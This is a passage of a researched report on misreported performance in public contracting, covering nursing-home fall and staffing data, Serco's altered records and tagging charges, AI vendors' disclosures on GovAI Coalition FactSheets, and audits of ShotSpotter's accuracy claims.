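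Accurate reporting was possible. About 3,800 homes reported an average of 94 percent of their falls, while about 3,900 others reported 33 percent. Sanghavi and Chen also checked severe pressure ulcers, wounds that form when a patient lies too long in one position, and found that homes had reported 68 percent of the cases that led to a hospital stay. States whose homes were better at reporting falls tended to be worse at reporting ulcers, so the difference was not simply that some homes were careful about everything. Falls were more common among White residents and ulcers among Black residents, and homes seem to have been most accurate about the kind of injury they saw most often. This suggests that habit and attention partly explain the differences, although homes had the same incentive to leave out both kinds of injury.

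Home health agencies have also underreported falls. In *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* (2023), the same office found that they had left out 55 percent of comparable falls among their Medicare patients.

CMS accepted both recommendations from the HHS Office of Inspector General, and in November 2025 it released specifications for a new measure that uses billing records as well as the nursing homes' own assessments. The experts who advised on the measure were evenly split. Some wanted to use bills only to correct the severity of falls that a home had already reported, which would still have let a home hide a fall by not reporting it. Others wanted to count falls that appeared only in the bills. The Office of Inspector General still lists both recommendations as unimplemented.

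### Staffing levels and star ratings

Until April 2018, CMS rated nursing homes' staffing from numbers the homes supplied for the two weeks before an inspection. It now uses daily payroll data, which is closer to an independent record. A 2010 law required this data, and CMS began collecting it in 2016. When Kaiser Health News compared the two methods in *'Like A Ghost Town'*, 7 in 10 of more than 14,000 homes had lower staffing under the new one, with an average decrease of 12 percent. A quarter of homes had no registered nurse at work on at least one day in the last three months of 2017.

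McKnight's *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels* reports that researchers at Harvard and Vanderbilt found the same 70 percent when they examined 15,399 homes. The discrepancy was largest at for-profit homes. In Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019), David Grabowski, one of the researchers, attributed the discrepancy to the old figures being self-reported and covering a period when staffing was abnormally high. The payroll data show that staffing rises around an inspection and returns to normal afterward. A home could therefore have reported those two weeks truthfully and still have given a false impression of the year.

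CMS discouraged people from comparing the methods because they cover different periods and count hours differently. Industry groups also objected, arguing for instance that payroll data may miss the extra hours of salaried staff and automatically deduct meal breaks. The researchers accepted that salaried hours might be inaccurate but pointed out that four in five nursing home employees are paid by the hour. The 12 percent is best read as the combined effect of inflated reports, unusual weeks and changed definitions. The homes still supply the payroll data, which the HHS Office of Inspector General describes as self-reported. These data are harder to falsify than a form filled in for an inspector, since they should match the wages the home paid.

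Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2016), in *Five-star ratings for sub-par service*, tried to estimate how many California nursing homes had inflated their ratings. They used records on 1,219 homes from 2009 to 2013, when homes reported their own staffing and quality measures. CMS started with the inspectors' star rating and added or subtracted stars based on the home's own figures, so a home with three stars from inspectors could reach five. Homes with an overall rating of three made an average profit of $10.44 per resident per day, while homes with five made $16.88.

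A home's self-reported scores had almost no correlation with its inspection score the following year (−0.09), though inspectors should have noticed some of the self-reported improvements if they had been real. Han and colleagues also looked at complaints to California's health department. Homes with the same inspection rating mostly had similar numbers of complaints, whether or not their own figures had earned them extra stars. Among homes with the same overall rating, the number of complaints varied with the inspection rating.

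This evidence is weaker than the matched falls. Inspections and complaints concern a home's overall quality, so they cannot establish that a particular figure was false, and the researchers acknowledge that they inferred inflation without observing it directly. To estimate its extent, they used records of homes that showed no sign of inflation to predict the highest rating each remaining home could plausibly have earned. Of 3,033 suspect yearly records, 184, or about 6 percent, exceeded that limit. A looser limit raised the number to 379. In a 2017 summary, *New Study Finds Some Nursing Homes Inflate Their Ratings Through Rosy Self-Assessments*, the NIHCM Foundation, which helped fund the work, attributed the inflation to a small percentage of homes. Larger and for-profit homes were the most likely to be among them.

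The estimates of 6 percent and 43 percent are compatible because they measure different things. The first is the share of suspect records with an overall rating too high to explain, and the second is the share of serious falls that homes failed to report. Many homes can leave out some falls without gaining a star. In the inspector general's data, five-star homes omitted 45 percent of falls and one-star homes 43 percent, so omissions were common at every level of the ratings.

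### Altered records in Cornwall

In Cornwall, in southwest England, individual employees changed individual records. The primary care trust, which bought health care for the county, paid the outsourcing company Serco to provide doctors at night and on weekends. Serco had run the service since 2006, and the contract that began in 2011 was worth an estimated £32 million over five years. Each month Serco reported how often it had met national standards, such as seeing emergency patients within an hour. It earned a green rating for meeting a standard in at least 95 percent of cases, amber for 90 to 94.9 percent and red for anything lower.

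In 2012 whistleblowers alleged that Serco staff were altering performance data. Serco then carried out a forensic audit, which the National Audit Office examined in its *Memorandum on the provision of the out-of-hours GP service in Cornwall* (2013). The forensic auditors found that two employees made 252 unauthorized changes between January and June 2012. They made 52 of these in the system that logged every call, for example by adjusting the time a doctor reached a patient's house. A change of a few seconds could be enough to meet a target. They made the other 200 in the spreadsheets that Serco used for its reports, most often by blaming a missed target on the patient without evidence.

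The changes affected only 0.2 percent of the 107,000 interactions with patients in those six months, but they were concentrated where they could alter a rating. In January 2012, nine of the ten emergency appointments started on time, but Serco reported that all ten had, which changed the rating from amber to green. In June, doctors saw 89.99 percent of urgent patients on time, which should have been rated red, but Serco reported 90.85 percent, which was rated amber. Of the 152 ratings the trust received over the six months, seven were too high, including one that was reported as green when it should have been red.

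The trust's own auditors had already looked for altered data and missed it. In March 2012 the trust had asked the accounting firm RSM Tenon to compare Serco's reports with the call system for a sample of 80 cases. The firm found one change, which Serco could justify, and concluded that the reports were accurate for that sample. With 252 changes among 107,000 interactions, a random sample of 80 would contain none of them about 83 percent of the time. Staff had also made some of the changes in the call system itself, and the comparison could not have caught those because the reports would have matched the altered data.

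Serco's audit succeeded because it covered every interaction and used records from outside the reporting chain. Two specialists spent about six weeks on it. They got logs of system changes directly from the software supplier, listened to recorded calls, and compared the system's times with logs kept by the drivers who took doctors to patients. Serco had investigated itself, and the trust hired PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to validate the results. Serco also told the National Audit Office that staff had probably made similar numbers of changes before January 2012. Serco chose not to check, so nobody knows when the changes began.

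Financial gain doesn't explain the changes very well. They didn't affect what the trust paid Serco, and the two employees didn't benefit financially or give a reason. Serco also continued to report many bad results to the trust, including a drop to about 70 percent in the share of calls it answered on time after it introduced a new system for assessing callers in May 2012. An independent review found no evidence that the service had been systematically unsafe. The altered figures were a small part of what Serco reported, but they mattered for the standards they affected.

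### Charges for people nobody was monitoring

In England and Wales, courts and prisons can require people to stay at home during set hours and wear an electronic tag. From 2005 two companies, G4S and Serco, fitted and monitored the tags, and the government paid them more than £700 million over the next eight years. The amount depended on how many cases the companies were handling, which they reported themselves.

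*The Ministry of Justice's electronic monitoring contracts* (National Audit Office, 2013) describes three billing practices that the ministry disputed. When a court had issued several orders for one person, the contractors charged for each order, although they had only one person to monitor. They kept charging after monitoring had stopped, for example because the person was in prison, until a court or other authority formally closed the order. They also charged from the day after their first attempt to install the equipment, even if they never installed it.

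In one of the most extreme cases, G4S charged about £4,700 for the 935 days after equipment had been removed from a person's home. In another, Serco billed about £15,500 over almost five years for a person, though it had never installed any equipment at their address. Both companies' computer systems required an end date for every order, and bail orders usually had none, so G4S entered the year 2020 and Serco the year 3000. Charges could then continue indefinitely if no one sent the paperwork to end an order.

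Neither company admitted lying. Serco said it had charged according to its genuine interpretation of the contract and had been open about it. G4S said the ministry should have known how it was billing and that it had explained its approach in writing in 2009, though its current managers no longer considered the approach appropriate for periods without monitoring. G4S offered £23.3 million in credit notes. The courts also contributed to the problem. In the 935-day case, a court confirmed within days that monitoring was no longer necessary but never sent the formal notice, and G4S did not ask for written confirmation until two years later. PwC, which audited the contracts for the ministry, estimated the potential overcharge at tens of millions of pounds. The Serious Fraud Office opened a criminal investigation two weeks before the National Audit Office published its account, so the account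 took no position on who had read the contract correctly.

The ministry had no count of its own to compare with the companies' figures. Courts and prisons knew whom they had ordered to wear tags, but nobody added up their requests. The Home Office, which originally ran the contracts, had planned to check performance by connecting to the companies' databases, but it abandoned the plan in 2006 because of technical problems transferring the data securely. Ministers therefore relied on the companies' figures, which counted orders rather than people, and gave Parliament some wrong answers about how many people were wearing tags.

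### Omission, loose definitions, error and fraud

Comparing two records can show that they differ without showing why. The reason matters because a buyer needs different remedies for a contractor that forgets, one that interprets the contract in its own favor and one that lies.

An omission is something that should be in the report but isn't, such as the missing falls. Better training may reduce omissions if staff are careless, but a buyer can detect them only by comparing the report with a list of events from another source. Rechecking the entries the contractor submitted won't reveal them.

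When a measure is loosely defined, the contractor may report every item truthfully but count something other than what the buyer has in mind. The tagging companies counted orders, while the ministry was thinking of people. Similarly, the company in the benefits example calculated its accuracy figure without the documents its system had handed back. A buyer can prevent much of this by defining each count in the contract and asking for the underlying numbers.

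An honest process should produce some errors in each direction. The National Audit Office found an error in Cornwall that was unrelated to the altered records. Between January and August 2011, a faulty spreadsheet changed earlier months' figures for abandoned calls every time Serco issued a new report. The trust could have noticed this by comparing two reports, but it never questioned them. Errors can also become one-sided without anyone intending to deceive. If a contractor corrects only the mistakes that hurt it, it will overstate its performance even if every correction is right. A Serco manager reviewed every call that the system had marked as a failure, in case it had really met the target, but nobody reviewed the successes. England's health care regulator, the Care Quality Commission, checked a small sample and found two calls that the system had wrongly marked as successes.

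Fraud requires someone to make a false statement knowingly, usually to gain by it. The Cornwall employees came closest to this by entering times and reasons that other evidence contradicted, but even that case is unusual because they gained nothing personally. No one has established how many falls were left out deliberately. CMS tells its inspectors to refer a home for investigation if they find inaccurate entries for three or more residents and signs that the staff member knew. That is hard to establish for an inspector who sees only a sample of residents during an annual visit.

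These distinctions matter less to a buyer deciding whether to rely on a figure than to a prosecutor. A family choosing a nursing home is equally misled whether staff concealed a fall or forgot to record it. A contractor may also mislead a buyer without reporting anything false, as the job-training agencies did by choosing when to close a trainee's file.

### How the problems came to light

In none of these cases did the contractor's regular reports lead the buyer to the problem.

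| Problem | What brought it to light | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Unreported falls | Researchers and government auditors matched hospital bills to assessments | Found in 2011–2017 and again in 2022–2023 |
| Overstated staffing | A new law required payroll data | About a decade |
| Altered records in Cornwall | Whistleblowers, followed by a full audit | At least six months, probably longer |
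| Disputed tagging charges | The ministry examined bidders' data for the next contract | About eight years |

The tagging dispute began in 2013, when the ministry asked bidders for supporting information and noticed that G4S's figures for the average length of an order looked odd. G4S could not explain them to the ministry's satisfaction. Around the same time, a former G4S employee made allegations about other practices. If the ministry had extended the contracts instead of rebidding them, the charges might have continued. But rebidding doesn't guarantee that anyone will check the figures. Cornwall's trust awarded Serco a new contract in 2011 based on its tender documents, and said afterward that knowing about the overstated figures would not have changed the decision.

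Independent evidence often existed long before anyone used it. CMS held both the hospital bills and the nursing homes' assessments throughout the years when the homes were omitting falls. Cornwall's drivers were already writing down when doctors arrived, and the courts had their own orders. No one had both access to the two sets of records and a reason to compare them.

Known scandals are a poor guide to how often contractors misreport. People hear about Cornwall and the tagging contracts because something went wrong, and nobody has audited a random sample of comparable British contracts in the same way. The nursing home evidence is much more representative because it covers serious falls among Medicare patients across the country, including falls in homes that reported accurately. But it is limited to one industry and to falls that led to a hospital stay, so the 43 percent figure can't be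 applied to an AI vendor.

The inspector general's method of matching hospital bills to reported falls could apply to the benefits agency better than the number it produced. The agency could start from caseworkers' corrections and successful appeals and check whether the vendor had counted each as an error. Like hospital bills, these are recorded for reasons unrelated to the vendor's accuracy score. The agency would still miss misreadings that no caseworker noticed and no applicant appealed, much as the inspector general missed falls that did not put anyone in the hospital. To find those misreadings, someone would have to reread documents that the system appeared to have read correctly.

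## What AI vendors tell public buyers about performance

No one can check a vendor's accuracy figure against other records unless the vendor supplies it and explains what it measures. Many companies that sell AI to US local governments do neither.

The best evidence of what vendors tell public buyers about performance comes from the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, a form that member agencies can send to vendors when considering a purchase. The city of San José, California, founded the coalition in 2023 to help state and local governments use AI responsibly, and by August 2025 it had more than 850 member agencies. The coalition keeps completed forms in a searchable registry. The questions cover a product's purpose, training data, test data, biases and weaknesses. One is "What is your current level of performance on these metrics?" Another is whether the vendor or an independent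 party has studied the system's accuracy, and whether the agency can see the study.

Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined how vendors had filled in the FactSheet. The form has 23 open questions, which vendors answer in free text. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a form is complete and leave each government to judge the answers. The researchers collected 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025, including some that are not public. They also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, for about 20 hours in total.

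Two researchers separately scored each answer in the FactSheets on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, and settled their disagreements by discussion. On testing, a vendor scored 1 if it gave only reassurances or nothing, 2 if it gave some information, such as a result without a method, and 3 if it explained how it tested the system, what it found, who did the testing and when it would test again.

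### What the vendors disclosed

Vendors were most forthcoming about what their products were for. Sixteen of the 39 got the top score for describing intended uses and limits, and many clearly explained a tool's purpose, such as helping to process building permits. They were much vaguer about training data, where 22 got the lowest score. One said it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and another said it had used "tens of thousands of images" without saying what they showed.

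Of the 39 FactSheets, 21 contained no performance results. In 18 of those 21, the vendor mentioned a performance measure, such as the share of words a transcription system gets wrong, but gave no number. The 18 FactSheets that did include some kind of result all fell short of the top score. No vendor reported a test on a publicly available dataset, which would have let a buyer run a competing product on the same cases.

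Some vendors gave numbers that had little to do with accuracy. One reported that its product cut the time spent writing reports by 70 to 90 percent. An agency would want to know that, but also how many of the faster reports contained mistakes.

One vendor of a staff chatbot gave a more informative answer, reporting that 79.5 percent of the chatbot's responses were correct and addressed the question, against a target of 90 percent. The answer scored 2 because the vendor didn't explain how it tested this. In another FactSheet for a staff chatbot, the vendor claimed "high accuracy" based on internal tests and customer feedback, and that answer scored 1. A buyer comparing the two might still prefer the second product, just as a family might prefer a nursing home that had left most of its residents' falls off its assessments.

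The scores measure how much vendors disclosed, so a vendor that made up a detailed test report would have scored 3. The researchers also had to decide which answers counted toward which score, because the scale wasn't designed for this form. These 39 vendors may disclose more or less than vendors in general. Hundreds of vendors have used the FactSheet, and those that submit one to a coalition for responsible AI are probably more open than most. But a vendor may tell a buyer more in a private meeting than on a form that competitors can read.

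### What a figure of 90 percent leaves out

One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the dataset or the metric. Kuehnert and colleagues treat an evaluation as a combination of the two, and a reader needs to know both to interpret the result.

Suppose a vendor sells a chatbot that answers residents' questions, and tested it on 1,000 questions. Of these, 800 were simple, such as when the library opens, and 200 depended on a person's circumstances, such as whether a tenant qualifies for a rebate. The chatbot answered 96 percent of the simple questions and 66 percent of the harder ones correctly, for an overall score of 90 percent. If residents of the city that buys it ask equal numbers of each kind, it will be right 81 percent of the time.

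The result also depends on what counts as correct. If 100 of the 900 correct answers were true but incomplete, such as telling a tenant about the rebate but not that applications close on Friday, a stricter tester would have reported 80 percent. A smaller test also makes the result less certain. If the vendor had asked only 50 questions and the chatbot had got 45 right, its true accuracy on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 96 percent.

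The coalition asks vendors what data they tested on and under what conditions, but it doesn't directly ask how many cases the test included or who decided which answers were correct. It could easily add those two questions, though vendors could answer them as vaguely as they answered the others.

### Why vendors hold back

Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they worried about who would read their answers on the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*. An earlier version of the form included a warning that answers might become public. Even if the coalition doesn't post a completed form, a competitor may be able to get it through a public records request. One vendor complained that "everything's FOIAed", referring to the Freedom of Information Act. Another wouldn't describe its methods because they were its "edge" over competitors. These concerns were greatest for small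 firms, which often lack lawyers to tell them what they can safely disclose.

Many vendors also build their products on a model from another company, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and don't know what data that company trained it on. This problem extends beyond the United States. According to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare full technical documentation for regulators, but companies that build on those models are entitled to only part of it. The companies are expected to cover the rest through written agreements with each other.

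Because the registry is public, vendors have a reason to treat the FactSheet as advertising. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product, and the completed FactSheets contain a lot of sales language, including a promise to "revolutionize government operations".

These reasons explain the missing training data better than the missing test results. A vendor can report that its chatbot answered 850 of 1,000 questions correctly without revealing how it works, and it can run that test without knowing how another company trained the underlying model. Publishing a result has its own risks, since a competitor may advertise a higher number and a customer may cite the figure in a dispute. An agency can't tell from a blank answer whether a vendor is hiding a poor score or has never tested its product, and either would be a good reason to ask more questions before buying.

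### Why buyers struggle to use the answers

Fuller answers would help only if someone at the agency could interpret them. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees involved in buying or overseeing technology in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Three of these researchers later worked on the FactSheet study, but the interviews cover a different group of people and more than a single form.

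One privacy specialist described asking vendors for their R-squared value, the share of the variation in an outcome that a model accounts for, but her department didn't know whether the number it got back was good. Published guidance on buying AI generally leaves each city to decide what value is good enough, because cities differ in how much risk they will accept. Cities also couldn't easily compare vendors, because each vendor had tested its product on its own data.

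Other employees weren't sure what to ask. When one city bought a chatbot, the risk that it would give residents wrong information was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor. Some agencies in the FactSheet study relied instead on certifications such as SOC 2, which covers how a company protects data but not whether its chatbot gives good advice.

Larger governments have similar trouble. US federal agencies told GAO that access to subject matter experts and early testing were among their main challenges in buying AI. In the United Kingdom, TransportXtra's *AI experts call for national guidance on local authority procurement* describes research from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. The institute found that local governments know much less about AI than the industry does, so they have difficulty judging suppliers' claims. The British technology industry's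 trade body, techUK, brought vendors and procurement staff together in March 2026 and afterward reported that questions about transparency and drift go unanswered in vendor conversations every day.

### Disclosure as the start of a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the FactSheet works poorly as a way to assess quality but can help a vendor and an agency begin a working relationship, in which the vendor discloses more as trust grows. One agency employee recalled a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it "felt safe in the relationship" and knew the question wasn't a trap.

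In TechBetter's *New research*, Ravit Dotan, who co-wrote the study, advises agencies to judge a FactSheet by whether it gives them enough to start a conversation. By that standard, even a weak answer can be useful. One vendor, asked when its system performs poorly, wrote that results "totally depend on the use case". An agency could reply by describing its own use and asking for results on similar cases. Another vendor wrote that it manages bias through mandatory human review, so an agency could ask who the reviewers are and how often they overrule the system.

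This fits the FactSheets fairly well. Vendors were most informative about intended use, and an agency can reasonably start by asking whether a product suits its needs. But it still needs performance results before it buys, and neither study tracked how often follow-up questions produced them.

The city interviews suggest that asking vendors about performance works only some of the time. One vendor of autonomous drones was open about the limits of its technology, which helped a city keep the drones out of places where they would be inaccurate. The researchers heard many more stories about vendors that refused to provide basic information. For example, vendors turned down cities' requests for accuracy figures by demographic group. A company that sold one city a gunshot detection system neither shared any evaluations after installing it nor explained how to evaluate it, so city staff had to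 invent their own measures.

Cities were better able to hold vendors to their standards when the employee reviewing an AI product could reject it. In one city, an IT director asked about a model's performance, and the vendor replied that the information was proprietary. Under city policy, that answer was unacceptable and AI purchases needed her approval, so she rejected the product. In other cities, the employees who reviewed AI could not block purchases, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

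A conversation with the vendor may also start too late or never start. City employees can often buy cheap software with a government purchasing card, or sign up for a free service, without a formal competition. Cities also join contracts that other governments have already negotiated. In these cases, employees may accept the vendor's standard terms. When a vendor adds AI features to software a city already depends on, the city may be unable to turn them off, let alone threaten to change vendors.

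Kuehnert and colleagues accept that conversation isn't enough, and recommend that the GovAI Coalition not base a quality certification on FactSheets alone. They recommend that governments combine the forms with trial runs, independent audits and their own tests. They also suggest that governments tell one another how past purchases turned out. This could especially help a small city, which may learn more from a neighbor that has used a product for a year than from anything the vendor writes.

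### Compulsory disclosure in other countries

Requiring disclosure doesn't necessarily give buyers better evidence. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compares official lists of AI systems in the United Kingdom and China. British central government bodies have to publish records of the algorithms they use, but they write the records themselves and no regulator reviews them. A department could therefore copy a vendor's accuracy figure into an official record without anyone checking it. In China, companies must register many public-facing AI services before launching them and give regulators an assessment of their security. The public sees only a short summary. This confidentiality should ease companies' fears about competitors, but it gives customers little additional evidence.

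Medical AI in Europe has a similar gap. A company needs a CE mark to sell a medical product in the European Union, and to get one it must provide clinical evidence, which the public can't see. Hospitals therefore often have to rely on published research. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) looked for peer-reviewed papers on 173 CE-marked AI products that analyze medical images. By March 2023, 66 percent had at least one paper, up from 36 percent of 100 products in a 2020 review. Among the 85 products in both reviews, the share rose from 39 to 81 percent, so vendors or outside researchers often publish evidence once a product has been on the market for a few years.

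These buyers have much more to read than the local governments that receive FactSheets, but they still face large gaps. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 products that look for possible tumors in lung scans. Public screening programs already use this kind of software, and Germany requires it for every screening scan. The researchers filled in a questionnaire about each product from public sources and asked the vendor to correct it. Six of the 16 vendors didn't complete it. Six products had no peer-reviewed evidence. The other ten had 60 studies between them, most of which measured diagnostic accuracy. Only four studies tested the software on new patients rather than past scans, and none measured whether patients' health improved. In 33 of the 60, the vendor funded the research, employed one of its authors or had some other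 connection to it.

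## What outside tests of deployed AI systems have found

In published studies, researchers usually test a product on cases they have gathered. A public buyer also needs to know how well the product works in its own service, on the cases that arise there and with its own staff acting on the results. Outsiders have seldom tested systems in that setting, but they have tested a gunshot detector, a hospital warning system and a job-matching service in some detail. The vendors of the gunshot detector and the hospital system had also reported their own accuracy figures, which can be compared with the outside results.

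### ShotSpotter's 97 percent

ShotSpotter uses a network of outdoor microphones to detect gunfire. When the microphones pick up a loud bang, software estimates where it came from and whether it was a gunshot. One of the vendor's employees then listens to the recording and either dismisses it or sends an alert to the police, ideally within a minute. The product is partly software and partly a service, like many of the AI purchases GAO examined.

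ShotSpotter, which renamed itself SoundThinking in 2023, advertised 97 percent accuracy and a false positive rate of 0.5 percent, citing confirmation from an outside firm it had hired. That firm, Edgeworth Economics, put accuracy in 2022 at 97.63 percent in its *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023). Police customers received 270,367 alerts that year and reported 0.36 percent of them to the vendor as false.

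These figures count an alert as correct unless a police department reports a possible error and the vendor's staff agree that it was one. Suppose officers arrive a few minutes after an alert and find no shell casings, victim or witness. They don't know whether anyone fired a gun, so they have no error to report, and the alert counts toward the 97 percent.

Some departments report far more errors than others, so Edgeworth tested whether this affected the accuracy figure. It first excluded the departments that reported least. In a second test, it included them but assumed that they had reported as often as the department at the 10th percentile, and that every extra report was a real error. Accuracy fell by less than 1 percent in each test. But a department at the 10th percentile still reports less often than nine in ten others, and neither test can detect errors that departments everywhere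 fail to report. Edgeworth therefore established that the vendor had correctly added up the errors it knew about, not that the system was 97 percent accurate.

### How New York's contract counted success

New York City's police department began using ShotSpotter in 2014 and had paid $45.4 million for it by June 2023. When the department renewed the contract in 2021, it added a requirement that the system detect 90 percent of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covered, excluding silenced guns and small calibers, and locate each shot within 25 meters. If the system fell short in a borough for at least two months in a quarter, the vendor owed the city a credit worth two weeks' fees for that borough.

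In June 2024 the city's chief financial officer published an audit of the contract, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*. It found that the department and the vendor calculated performance as

alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + gunfire missed)

Missed gunfire includes shots the sensors never picked up and shots that the software or a reviewer dismissed as something else. The vendor supplies the number of alerts, and the police report the misses to the vendor.

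The standard describes the share of gunfire detected, which is T/(T + M), where T is the number of alerts for real gunfire and M is the number of misses. The contract instead uses (T + F)/(T + F + M), where F is the number of false alerts. Because F is in both the numerator and the denominator, each false alert raises the score.

In Manhattan in February 2022, for example, the vendor sent 105 alerts and missed 30 shootings, so it scored 105/135, or 78 percent, and failed. If it had sent another 165 alerts for car backfires, it would have scored 270/300, or 90 percent, and passed without detecting any more shootings. The score is also a poor measure of how much gunfire the system caught. The auditors did not publish a confirmation rate for Manhattan that month, but if police had found evidence of a shooting after a fifth of the alerts, the system would have caught 21 of the 51 shootings for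 which there was evidence, or 41 percent.

The count of misses is also incomplete. The police can report a miss only if they learn of the shooting some other way, such as a 911 call, and SoundThinking says that 75 to 80 percent of shootings in New York are never reported to 911. If that is right, and the sensors miss unreported gunfire about as often as reported gunfire, the actual number of misses could be 120 to 150 rather than 30. The Manhattan score would then have been between 41 and 47 percent even if all 105 alerts had been real.

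The standard had some effect. SoundThinking failed it in Manhattan in eight months of 2022, the city deducted credits from the company's bills, and the company moved and replaced sensors in Harlem. Scores then rose above 90 percent in all five boroughs every month from January to June 2023. The auditors did not report that SoundThinking sent extra alerts to pass, and the company's reviewers dismiss most of the sounds the sensors pick up. But the contract had no penalty for false alerts, so the company had a financial reason to send an alert when in doubt.

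### One month of alerts, three accuracy figures

The auditors also looked at what police found when they responded. New York's police count an alert as a confirmed shooting if they have evidence such as a casing, a victim, a video, a witness or a 911 call. They confirmed 20 percent of alerts in July 2022 and 17 percent in September. From January to June 2023, when the system was meeting the contract standard in every borough, they confirmed between 8 and 13 percent of alerts each month.

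In June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings, found that 47 had another cause, such as firecrackers, and could not determine whether the other 771 were shootings. An accuracy figure for the month depends almost entirely on how those 771 are counted.

| Treatment of the 771 unsettled alerts | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | (122 + 771) ÷ 940 | 95% |
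| Leave them out | 122 ÷ (122 + 47) | 72% |
| Count them as wrong | 122 ÷ 940 | 13% |

Edgeworth's method is closest to the one in the first row, but New York's police judged 5 percent of June 2023 alerts to be false, about 14 times the rate that customers as a whole reported to the vendor in 2022. That month, or New York itself, may have been unusual. Departments may also leave most of the false alerts they find unreported. New York's contract gave its police little reason to report them, since false alerts didn't affect the score.

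SoundThinking (2024) replied to the comptroller that the audit "measures the wrong thing" because it ignored whether the system alerts police to gunfire quickly and saves lives. The vendor's most detailed objection was that an unconfirmed alert may still be real gunfire, because a revolver doesn't eject its casings, a gunman may pick them up or fire from a car, and witnesses often refuse to talk. It attached recordings of unconfirmed alerts and said even an untrained listener could tell they were gunshots. The police department added that detectives sometimes confirm a shooting later, although it doesn't track how often.

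The vendor is right that an unconfirmed alert isn't necessarily a false one, so the 13 percent figure is a minimum. *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) goes too far in saying that the system sent police to "car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87 percent of the time". But the same argument undermines the 97 percent figure, which counts unconfirmed alerts as correct. The police records for June 2023 are consistent with any accuracy from 13 to 95 percent.

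To narrow that range, someone would have to find out what the unsettled sounds were. For instance, independent experts could listen to them mixed in with recordings of known gunshots and fireworks. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law review article, argues that the vendor largely skipped the validation testing and error analysis that developers of forensic methods are supposed to do. The comptroller's audit didn't fill this gap either. It called for a more meaningful standard, and the police replied that they were open to one but that the auditors hadn't recommended any.

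The audit does contain the data for a more useful measure, which is how much the system adds to what police would have known anyway. Of the 122 confirmed shootings, 89 also led to a 911 call. Police might never have heard about the other 33 without an alert, which is one additional shooting for every 28 alerts. Officers also arrived 1 minute and 38 seconds sooner after alerts than after 911 calls about outdoor gunfire, and the true difference is probably larger because people take time to call. However, officers spent 427 hours investigating alerts that they could not confirm or found to be false. A city could reasonably decide either way about whether the system is worth the money, but it would need these numbers, and the contract did not require any of them.

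### Chicago's missing outcomes

*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), by the Chicago Office of Inspector General, examined all 50,176 alerts to which the city sent police between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers recorded evidence of a gun-related crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1 percent. The city had no recorded outcome for 8,346 alerts, and without those the share was 10.9 percent. Even if every missing outcome had been a gun crime, the share of all alerts would have been only 26 percent.

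The word "confirmed" could also mislead anyone comparing the two cities. The Chicago report describes all 50,176 alerts as confirmed, because the vendor's reviewers had approved them. New York's auditors used the word only when police had evidence of a shooting.

Deborah Witzburg, the deputy inspector general, said in *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence* (2021) that the study was "not about technological accuracy, it's about operational value". Her office also found that some officers had cited the frequency of alerts in a neighborhood as part of their reason for stopping people or patting them down, an effect that accuracy figures would not measure. If many of those alerts were false, the errors affected people unconnected to any particular alert. Eight months before the report came out, the city had extended its $33 million contract by two years.

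These audits describe the system as it was between 2020 and 2023, and cities have since made different decisions about it. New York's comptroller refused to register the contract renewal in February 2025, but for procedural reasons unrelated to the audit. Chicago no longer uses ShotSpotter, and its search for a replacement had stalled by June 2026 (ABC7 Chicago, 2026, *Chicago's search for ShotSpotter replacement stalls amid delays from Procurement Department*). In November, the city council gave procurement officials 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). Denver is letting its contract expire after more than a decade (Lavezzorio, 2026, *Denver police letting ShotSpotter contract expire after more than a decade*).

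Detroit's city council voted five to four in June 2026 to renew its ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract for $2.1 million (WRGA, *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract*, 2026). A month earlier, a summary from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2026) had cited a study that found ShotSpotter had no effect on arrests for homicides or nonfatal shootings in the city. Houston had decided not to renew its contract, partly because only 5 percent of alerts over two years led to an arrest.

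Phoenix uses a competing detector called FireFLY, and in December 2026 its council agreed to spend up to $6.1 million to keep it for five years. *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (Buchanan, 2026) describes two 2026 reviews of research on gunshot detectors. One found no consistent reduction in crime, and the other found no evidence that the technology improves public safety. Most of that research concerns ShotSpotter, so it isn't conclusive evidence of how well FireFLY works. The Phoenix police say their own evaluation found that response times fell from 18 minutes to 12, but they had not provided the recent evaluations that Buchanan requested.

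### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when hospitals treat it early. Epic, whose electronic records many US hospitals use, built a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold. The company reported that the model's area under the curve, a standard measure of accuracy, was 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

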